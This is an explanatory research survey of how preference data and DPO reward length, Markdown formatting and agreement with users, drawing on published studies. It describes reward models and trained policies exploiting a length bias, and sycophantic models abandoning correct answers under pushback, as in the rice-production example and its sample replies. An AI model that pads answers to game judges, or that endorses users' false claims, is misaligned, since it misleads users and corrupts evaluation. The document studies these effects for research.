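UltraFeedback has the largest gap in the table. Zhang and colleagues describe its biases as less pronounced than those of other datasets, and suggest that GPT-4's ratings depended less on form because it had to score honesty, truthfulness and other qualities separately. But their figures show a wider length gap in UltraFeedback than in the Arena votes. They counted 340,025 pairs, several for each prompt, so a DPO dataset that keeps one pair per prompt could have a different gap.

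The near-equality in Tulu 3 is an average over a mixture, so opposite preferences for length in its component datasets may be cancelling out.

When a strong model writes the chosen responses and a weak model the rejected ones, either set can be longer. In Geng and colleagues' data, the chosen responses were generally shorter. They suspect that the very small models behind the rejected responses sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. The Olmo 3 developers used the same recipe for Dolci Instruct DPO, the preference set for their non-reasoning models. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, and the larger model wrote more. *Olmo 3* reports that the difference in length was limited to 100 tokens, but only in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data. This removes the pairs with the largest differences but doesn't balance the rest, since a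 dataset in which every chosen response was 90 tokens longer than the rejected one would still pass the filter.

### Whether raters favour length itself

Preferred answers can be longer on average even if raters don't care about length, because better answers may need more words. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how well length alone predicts the labels in three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions, and Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. RLCD consists of synthetic conversations in which a model was instructed to write a good reply and a bad one. Always picking the longer response matched 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

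The reward models they trained on these labels relied much more heavily on length. Across eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues then discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every difference in length. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, although it also had fewer pairs to learn from. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9% and the correlation with length disappeared, so a reward model could learn something other than length from that dataset. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

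Their record of training on individual pairs suggests that a small imbalance had such a large effect because length was easy to learn and many other patterns were hard. The reward models continued to score the two responses about equally in most pairs. In most of the pairs they learned to rank confidently, the longer response was the preferred one, and their confident errors nearly always favored the longer response.

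These results describe reward models, but some evidence about LLM judges comes closer to holding quality fixed. Zhang and colleagues give an example from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. The task was to categorize a news headline. Both answers were "Arts & Culture", but GPT-4 preferred the one that also repeated the headline. A single case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the averages on AlpacaEval, where winning answers had 298 words and losing ones 200. Park and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models, in which a model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers.

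Human raters are harder to assess. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that ratings in PRISM tracked features such as length and formatting at least as closely as they tracked text-based measures of the qualities people said they wanted. The responses also differed in substance, so a human preference for length at equal quality is plausible but not established. To isolate it, researchers would have to ask people to choose between an answer and a copy padded without new information.

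### How much of the gain in RLHF was length

Before anyone examined length in DPO, Singhal and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with these reward models. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward also rose, and they wanted to know how much of the increase came from longer answers.

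They sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bucket. Answers in the same bucket have nearly the same length, so added length can explain little of any improvement there. On WebGPT the total reward rose by 0.82, but the average rise within buckets was 0.02, or about 2% of the total. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's share may have been higher partly because the model's answers were already close to the length limit and had less room to grow.

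The WebGPT figure needs some caution because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so many length buckets held only answers from before or only answers from after. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain unrelated to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so most of the improvement in reward on WebGPT and RLCD came from longer answers.

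They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The reward is highest when the answer hits the target. LLM judges preferred models trained with this reward to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For models trained with the learned rewards, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of human choices added almost nothing beyond what a length target could achieve.

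### DPO lengthens answers beyond its data

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and never scores new answers during training, so it was unclear whether it would have the same problem. Park and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and TL;DR. They trained with three values of $\beta$ (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05) and sampled 256 answers from each model. On average, these answers were about twice as long as the responses in the preference data, and many were longer than almost anything in it. Models trained with a smaller $\beta$ wrote longer answers.

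Most of this growth happened early. In a run on HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, but length and distance from the reference model kept increasing. Other developers had also noticed that DPO seemed to finish learning after a few hundred steps. Park and colleagues think this happens because the model quickly exploits GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of the data.

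The experiment covers one model size and two datasets of short responses, so the factor of two may not hold for other models or datasets. It does show that the length gap in the data poorly predicts how much the model's response length changes. Someone who looked only at HH-RLHF's four-token difference would have expected very little change.

### Why a sum over tokens can reward length

The loss itself may be part of the cause, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02, perhaps because both are in a style the reference model seldom uses. A chosen response of 400 tokens then has a log-ratio of 8, and a rejected response of 200 tokens has a log-ratio of 4. Multiplying the difference by $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of 0.4, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.51 even though the policy has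 learned nothing that distinguishes the two responses in content.

If we divide each log-ratio by the length of its response, the advantage disappears. Both 8/400 and 4/200 equal 0.02, so the margin is zero and the loss returns to 0.69.

When the shorter response wins, the same uniform rise puts the chosen response 4 behind. Across a dataset, the rise helps to the extent that chosen responses are longer on average. In UltraFeedback, they are longer by 47 words, which is at least 47 tokens, so a rise of 0.02 per token gives them an average lead of at least 0.94 before multiplying by $\beta$. In HH-RLHF, the gap is 3.9 tokens and the lead is only 0.08. The sum over tokens could therefore be a strong influence in UltraFeedback, but it can't by itself explain why answers doubled in length with HH-RLHF.

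A rough calculation shows how easily length can drift when the data are this balanced. A model's answer ends when it produces a special end token. If a model has a 1 in 80 chance of ending after each token, its answers average 80 tokens. If the chance falls to 1 in 160, the average doubles, but the log-probability of continuing at each token rises by only about 0.006. The lower probability of the end token affects both responses equally and cancels. For the average HH-RLHF pair, the change moves the difference between the log-ratios by about 0.02. Doubling the length therefore barely changes the loss, so the labels do little to encourage it and almost nothing to prevent it. This calculation doesn't explain why the drift in Park and colleagues' experiments was toward longer answers.

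They looked for the answer in the implicit reward (the scaled log-ratio). It had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the trained model's own answers. They think the implicit reward is reasonable on responses like those in the data but favours length on unfamiliar ones, as an ordinary reward model can when reinforcement learning leads a policy to produce unfamiliar responses.

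The contrast is real, but some of it may come from how implicit reward is calculated. A policy tends to assign higher probability than the reference model does to the tokens in its own answers. Their log-ratios are therefore positive on average, and adding up more of them usually gives a larger sum. Longer samples would tend to have a higher implicit reward even if DPO had taught the model nothing about length. Dividing each implicit reward by the number of tokens before computing the correlation would help separate this effect from what the model learned about length.

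### Penalising length or averaging over it

Park and colleagues' remedy changes the objective from which DPO follows. They subtract a charge of $\alpha$ for every token in the answer:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The derivation then runs as before, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\right)$$

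and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

The term $Z(x)$ cancels as before. If $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the new margin is

$$m = \beta(\rho_c - \rho_r) + \alpha\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because a longer chosen response makes the margin larger, and a larger margin reduces the weight on the pair. When the longer response wins, the length term already accounts for part of the label, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. When the shorter response wins, the length term favors the losing response, and the policy has to learn more to overcome it. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a difference of 200 tokens, the starting weight is 0.12 if the longer response won and 0.88 if the shorter one did.

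Suppose raters award $\lambda$ points per token, so their reward is quality plus $\lambda|y|$. Ordinary DPO would learn both parts. With the penalty, the policy's implicit reward becomes quality plus $(\lambda - \alpha)|y|$. Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\lambda$ would exactly remove the preference for length, while a larger value would teach the model to be terse. Nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, so developers have to find $\alpha$ by trial.

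Length-normalised DPO instead uses the average log-ratio per token:

$$m = \beta\left(\frac{\rho_c}{|y_c|} - \frac{\rho_r}{|y_r|}\right)$$

The table compares the methods for a pair with responses of 400 and 200 tokens, with $\beta = 0.1$ throughout and $\alpha = 0.01$ for the penalty.

| | Ordinary DPO | Length penalty | Length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight if the longer response won | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
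| Starting weight if the shorter response won | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Change in margin from +0.02 per token in both, longer response chosen | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

Normalisation removes the advantage that a long response gets from having more terms in its sum. It doesn't change the labels, so if raters reward elaboration, the policy can still learn to make elaborate phrasing more likely, token by token. The length penalty counteracts the preference for length in the labels and leaves the sum unchanged. It can also be interpreted as a deduction for length in the RLHF objective. The normalised loss has no such interpretation because the derivation requires the whole log-ratio.

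Averaging has another drawback when quality depends on a few words. If a correction in one sentence contributes 4 to the log-ratio and the rest of the response contributes nothing, the average is 0.1 in a response of 40 tokens but 0.01 in one of 400, so the same correction counts for a tenth as much in the longer response. Developers also need a much larger $\beta$ because per-token averages are small.

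In Park and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept average lengths close to the SFT model's. GPT-4's verdicts hardly changed, with a slight gain on HH-RLHF and a slight loss on TL;DR, neither statistically significant. This is a good result given that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and these were much shorter. Park and colleagues also compared models with the same average length, some trained with a large $\beta$ and others with the penalty and a small $\beta$. The penalised models won more often, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR. Unlike the penalty, which targets length, a large $\beta$ restrains everything the model might learn from the pairs.

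The penalised model also kept improving for longer. In a two-pass run on HH-RLHF, its win rate rose steadily and finished above ordinary DPO's. Its answers were little more than half as long, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model was less than 40% as large.

### When the extra words are information

Extra words can make an answer more complete, although the discussion so far has treated length as a nuisance. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate, and one of their experiments supports this. They generated eight answers with the WebGPT SFT model and kept the longest, which averaged 141 tokens. Judges preferred these to ordinary SFT answers only 48% of the time. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens, and judges preferred its answers 56% of the time.

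The longer set did not do better, so the judges were not just counting words. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model made the difference by discouraging repetition, so the policy had to add description to make its outputs longer. When they removed the penalty, the model wrote 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. Rewarding length had apparently taught the model to add content and not just text, which the judges liked.

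Length-controlled evaluation offers a partial reply to this objection. It leaves open whether long answers are good and asks how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as its rival's. According to Zhang and colleagues, the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and uses it to predict the win rate at a length difference of zero. In its simplest form, the regression is

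$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta\ell)$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length on a given prompt, $b$ is the effect of each extra word and $a$ is the advantage that remains at equal length. Suppose a model's answers are 100 words longer than the reference answers and win 60% of the time. If $b$ is 0.004, length accounts for the whole lead, and the adjusted win rate is 50%. If $b$ is 0.002, half of the lead on the logistic scale remains, and the adjusted rate is 55%.

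If a model wrote far more than its rival on every prompt, the figure for equal length would be an extrapolation. Like other adjustments for length, the method also somewhat lowers the score of a model whose long answers are more complete. It is most useful alongside the raw win rate, because length is unlikely to explain the success of a model that leads on both. Park and colleagues point to AlpacaEval results in which the best open models matched strong commercial ones on raw win rate but fell well behind after correction for length, which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from verbosity.

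### Lists, headings and bold type

Correcting for length does not correct for formatting. On AlpacaEval, 32% of winning answers contained bold type, compared with 9% of losing ones. Part of this difference may reflect length, though, because longer answers contain more material to organise.

Movva and colleagues adjust their reported win-rate changes for length. In the Arena votes, using Markdown (the plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type) raised the win rate by 19 points, so a formatted response won about 60% of the time against an unformatted one of equal length. The feature occurred in 45% of pairs, which gives a model many chances to learn it. The effect was larger in Community Alignment, where writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, so prose won only about 26% of the time.

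Formatting can be a legitimate preference, since a list of steps is often easier to follow than a paragraph. But LLM judges seem to favour formatting more than this justifies. Zhang and colleagues collected 200 responses for each of several patterns and had judges compare versions with and without the pattern. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the one with a list 75.8% of the time. FsfairX, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues ran on five DPO datasets, preferred bold type 95.5% of the time. Some of its agreement with those datasets' labels may have come from formatting.

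Lists were more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, in both human-labelled and GPT-4-labelled data. They appeared in 39% of preferred Arena responses and 32% of rejected ones. In UltraFeedback the figures were 34% and 23%, again a wider gap than in the Arena votes, even though GPT-4 scored each quality separately. Bold type was rare in UltraFeedback, appearing in 3% of preferred responses and 2% of rejected ones.

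DPO can magnify these habits as it does length. Zhang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model write five responses to each of about 59,000 UltraFeedback prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the chat model on the resulting pairs. They did this with four reward models, three of which had been trained on data that included a small share of deliberately biased pairs. All four DPO-trained models used both bold type and lists more often than the original, even though the fourth reward model had been trained only on pairs without such patterns and had shown almost no preference for lists when tested directly, with a win rate of 51%. Perhaps the responses with lists were better in other ways, and DPO reinforced the lists along with those qualities.

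Methods that control length don't necessarily limit formatting. Storm-7B, trained with repeated rounds of DPO with a length penalty, still used bold type in 84% of its AlpacaEval answers. A version of Google's Gemma 2 trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO whose loss also accounts for length, used bold type in 91%, compared with 87% for the standard Gemma 2 chat model.

People also disagree about formatting more than the averages suggest. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate effect for each Community Alignment annotator, assuming these effects are normally distributed. The preference between paragraphs and bullet points varied most from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Although prose was the least popular feature in the dataset, they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer it. DPO on the pooled labels can't distinguish these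 annotators from the rest and would push the model toward bullet points for everyone. Letting a preference predictor learn this one preference from 16 of an annotator's conversations raised its AUC on that person's remaining choices by about 1.1 points.

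## Agreeable openers and agreement with the user

We can spot a bulleted list from the response alone, but to tell whether a response agrees with the user, we also need to know what the user said. To tell whether agreeing was a fault, we need to know whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that researchers often measure sycophancy as agreement with the user, although agreement can be appropriate. A claim that preference data rewards flattery may therefore rest on evidence about politeness, or about agreement with users who were right.

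### One wrong correction and four replies

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologises and changes its answer to India.

Suppose the user had also argued that India must grow the most rice because it exports the most. India is the largest exporter, but the claim about production is false. Here are four ways a model could reply.

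| Reply | Has the phrase "you're right" | Comforts the user | Agrees with the true claim | Agrees with the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology: "You're right on both counts, I apologise. It was India." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Partial concession: "You're right that India exports the most, but China grew more." | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sympathetic correction: "It's frustrating when statistics seem to conflict. China grew the most." | no | yes | no | no |
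| Bare reversal: "India grew the most rice in 2020." | no | no | no | yes |

Only the apology and the bare reversal are sycophantic, because they endorse something false. A search for "you're right" would find the apology but miss the bare reversal, and it would also flag the partial concession, which is accurate.

Real models also sometimes admit a mistake without changing their answer. Sharma and colleagues challenged five assistants' answers to factual and mathematical questions in this way. GPT-4 admitted a mistake on 42% of questions but changed its answer on only 32%, so on at least 10% it admitted a mistake and kept its answer. For Claude 1.3, the figures were 98% and 86%. These models are long out of date, but the gap is a reason not to count apologies as changed answers.

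### Matching the user's beliefs in HH-RLHF

To find out whether human labels reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each pair on 24 features, such as how truthful, polite, funny or concise they were. Two of the features concern how well a response matches the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, one covering those the user states and the other those the user implies.

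They then fitted a single logistic regression to all the features at once:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j \phi_j\Big)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is +1 if response A shows more of feature $j$, −1 if response B does, and 0 if GPT-4 saw no difference. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the effect of the feature when the responses tie on all the others. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior assumption, here that each effect is probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, and updates it with the data. A feature therefore gets a sizeable coefficient only if responses that show more of it are consistently preferred or consistently rejected in the labels.

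The largest effects moved the probability of winning by about 6 percentage points. A response that led on one such feature and tied on the rest would win about 56% of the time, 12 points more often than the other response. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some runs where the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid one of the other features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

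Together the features predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The gap between Movva and colleagues' SAE features and a reward model on HH-RLHF was much larger, perhaps partly because GPT-4's input, unlike the SAE's, included the prompt.

The agreement feature is too broad to establish that HH-RLHF rewards sycophancy, because it covers responses that match either a preference or a belief the user has stated. Giving a meatless recipe to a user who mentions being vegetarian counts as agreement, and so does going along with a user who wrongly believes that India grows the most rice. The regression holds truthfulness fixed, so the effect should not arise merely because agreeing responses were more accurate, provided that GPT-4's truthfulness ratings are correct.

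Another experiment by the same team isolates agreement with false claims. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they generated 4,096 responses that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, to get the most convincing version. They then used the reward model that Anthropic had trained for Claude 2 to compare this response with truthful ones.

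This reward model scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It may have been partly rewarding detail, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

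The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the sycophantic responses were not flattering them. They also had no internet access. Their errors probably show how hard it is to recognise a well-written falsehood, rather than a liking for agreement, but a dataset built from such votes would still reward false agreement.

### Warmth in advice and in PRISM ratings

With personal advice, there is often no fact that settles whether the user is right. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, therefore define sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. Their evaluation, ELEPHANT, covers five behaviours, four of which they measured in preference data:

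- Emotional validation reassures the user and offers empathy without criticism.
- Indirect language hedges and makes suggestions instead of telling the user what to do.
- Indirect action recommends coping or reflection when the user may need to change the situation.
- Accepting framing means taking the user's assumptions for granted. One user asks how to become more fearless after nearly being hit by a car while longboarding. A response that gives tips accepts the framing, and one that points out that some fear is useful challenges it.

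The researchers identified 1,404 advice queries in preference datasets: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS and 99 from UltraFeedback. They used GPT-4o to mark which behaviours each response showed. Preferred responses had significantly more emotional validation and indirect language than the others, but did not differ significantly in indirect action or accepting framing (leaving the user's assumptions unchallenged).

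The absence of a difference in framing is weak evidence, however, because few pairs may have given raters a choice on framing. On a separate set of advice questions, eight language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses on average, compared with 60% for human advisers. If two responses each have an independent 90% chance of accepting the framing, exactly one of them accepts it in only 18% of pairs. Raters would then have few chances to show that they dislike unchallenged assumptions.

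The differences that did appear are probably modest. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a later version of the ELEPHANT study, covering four preference datasets, found significant but small differences. The comparison also doesn't adjust for length, and a longer response has more room for a sympathetic sentence.

Chen and colleagues made that adjustment in their study of PRISM, where participants rated each response from 1 to 100. They counted validation phrases from a fixed list, such as "great question", "I completely understand", "thank you for sharing" and "you are right". They estimated how the count related to the rating among responses to the same prompt, holding constant eleven other features, as well as the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen.

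An increase of one standard deviation in validation phrases was associated with ratings 0.09 points higher, compared with 5.56 points for the same increase in length. Ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points, so the effect of the phrases is negligible. There was also little sign that some participants' liking for the phrases cancelled out others' dislike. The researchers' main estimate of how much the effect varied between people was zero, though a second method was too imprecise to confirm this.

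The two results measure different things, so they can differ even though about two-thirds of the queries in the ELEPHANT comparison came from PRISM. A judge such as GPT-4o can recognise comfort in any wording, including the sympathetic correction about rice, which contains none of the listed phrases. Cheng and colleagues also looked only at advice.

Chen and colleagues' regression also adjusts for which model wrote the response, and this may matter too. If participants liked certain models partly because those models were warm, the regression would count that preference as an effect of the model and not of the phrases. A policy trained with DPO on the same choices could still learn to use the phrases because they are more common in the popular models' responses.

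The phrase count also covers the whole response, so it doesn't measure openers specifically. The estimate comes from replies to the user's first message, before the model has given an answer that the user could dispute, so it is weak evidence about whether raters reward "you're right" when a user wrongly corrects the model.

### When the more agreeable response wins

Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled whether the user's claim deserved agreement, which the other studies did not do. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment and kept those containing at least one claim. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the claims into categories such as valid, invalid, contested and unsupported. It also rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). In a check on 299 responses, the grading method matched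 the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

The margin in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column, calculated from the published shares, leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen more agreeable | Equal | Chosen less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable response wins, ties excluded |
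|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Ties are the most common result in all three datasets. The researchers call the preference for agreement weak, which is fair for the dataset as a whole. A tied pair gives DPO no signal for or against agreement, so the margin is a good guide to the net push across the data.

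But the ties also make raters look more indifferent than they were. When the two responses differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena. That is a win-rate change of about 18 points, close to the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown in Arena. The comparison is rough because only their figure is adjusted for length. Still, if the Arena preference for Markdown is a concern, this preference is too. In Community Alignment the equivalent figure is only 5 points.

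Whether the preference is a problem depends on which claims it applies to. Here are the margins for some of the groups that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
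| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the published comparison, the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment is largest when the claim is valid. HH-RLHF annotators showed little preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, and Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred responses that resisted them. This supports the researchers' conclusion that agreement is often rewarded most where it is appropriate.

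Arena is a clear exception. Its largest margin in the comparison, 23.4 points, is for invalid claims about morals or relationships, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. Arena voters may have been judging replies to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF annotators were playing a user for a task. People may tolerate disagreement more when the opinion isn't theirs. The prompts also differ, so the data can't show whether this explains the difference.

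The stakes of the conversation also had opposite effects, with the margin rising from 7.8 for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Arena but falling from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Overall, preferred responses in these two datasets were slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference.

### From raters' tastes to flattering models

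A common explanation of sycophancy has three steps, each of which needs its own evidence: raters like agreement, so preference data rewards it, and training on that data makes models flatter their users.

The 2026 results mainly weaken the first premise. Raters do choose the more agreeable response somewhat more often, but in many of these cases the user was right. The explanation depends on raters liking unwarranted agreement, and only the Arena votes provide much evidence that they do. In the PRISM data, stock phrases of validation barely raise a response's rating once other features are held fixed.

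The second step could still hold under a weaker premise. Suppose raters reward agreement only when the user is right, and users are right in most of the pairs. The labels then favour agreement on average. A model that can't reliably tell true claims from false ones could learn to agree in general, because agreement predicts the labels well. The same problem arises with length and completeness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility for agreement, but they examined labels and did not train a model on them.

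Preference labels can reward agreement even when they come from an LLM judge rather than a person, because the judge's instructions can favour it. The same team had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that validate the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that followed these rubrics. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics emphasised the opposite of each value. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. For 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment didn't use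 DPO, but it shows how preference labels can come to favour agreement even if nobody likes flattery.

The last step, from data to model, requires a comparison of models before and after preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families at each published stage of training. Two of them, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, used DPO, and SmolLM3 used a related method called APO. The researchers used three benchmarks:

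- SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it, as in the rice example.
- The Perez benchmark measures how often a model sides with the opinions of a user who has described their background and beliefs.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy. The combined score here is mostly about emotional validation and indirect language.

The table gives the scores for the two DPO-trained families, where higher means more sycophantic.

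| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Change during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
| Perez | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

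Most of the sycophancy was there before DPO began. On ELEPHANT, SFT raised the scores by 27 to 31 points, and DPO changed them by at most 4. In every comparison, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Sharma and colleagues had seen something similar in Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning started.

Yang and colleagues stress that preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But all four increases were among the six comparisons that involved DPO-trained models. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic on all three benchmarks. The average change over the six DPO comparisons is small, at +1.7 points, but it gives no reason to think that DPO is harmless here. On SycEval, the benchmark closest to the wrong correction about rice, Olmo 3 became more sycophantic and the other model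 family became less so.

The researchers also looked for the source in the training data. In each model's internal numbers, they found a direction that distinguishes sycophantic answers from others. They checked that pushing the model along this direction changed its behaviour, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In two of the three families, preference datasets scored about as high on average as SFT datasets. But there is far more SFT data, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all from SFT. The researchers caution that a high score suggests a dataset had an influence but doesn't prove it.

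These results weaken the claim that preference data is the main cause of sycophancy, so a fix confined to the preference stage could leave most of it in place. Human preferences may still play a part. Example answers for SFT often come from other chat models, which may have learned to flatter during their own preference training. Models can also pick up sycophancy from preference pairs that look neutral, so the pairs could contribute even without a visible reward for flattery. And if preference labels strongly penalised sycophancy, DPO should reduce it, but it did so clearly in only one of the six comparisons.

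### Why the first words may matter more than their length suggests

"You're right" makes up a tiny part of a 200-word response, but a language model writes from left to right, and each word affects what is likely to follow. If we call the opener $o$ and the rest of the response $s$, the log-ratio in the DPO loss splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, o)}$$

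Training can therefore fit a label by making the opener more likely, changing what follows it, or both. Suppose a model begins with "You're right" 20% of the time when a user wrongly objects, and that it abandons its correct answer 90% of the time after that opener and 10% of the time after any other. Overall, it abandons its correct answer 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1).

If DPO raises the probability of the opener from 20% to 40% and changes nothing else, the model gives in to wrong corrections 42% of the time, much more often than before. For a pair in which only the chosen response has the opener, this change lowers the loss only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65 at $\beta = 0.1$.

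The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on how likely the model is to agree fully after the opener. If "You're right" usually led to a partial concession, the harm would be much smaller.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found evidence that much of what models learn from preference data comes from the beginning of each response. They truncated the responses in preference datasets and trained reward models and DPO models on what remained. Models trained on the first half of each response, or less, performed about as well as models trained on full responses, and sometimes better.

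This makes it plausible that openers have a disproportionate influence, but the first half of a response often also contains the answer, the overall structure and any refusal, so the signal could come from any of these. A direct test would remove or swap only the opening phrase in each pair, retrain the model, and count how often it accepts wrong corrections from users.

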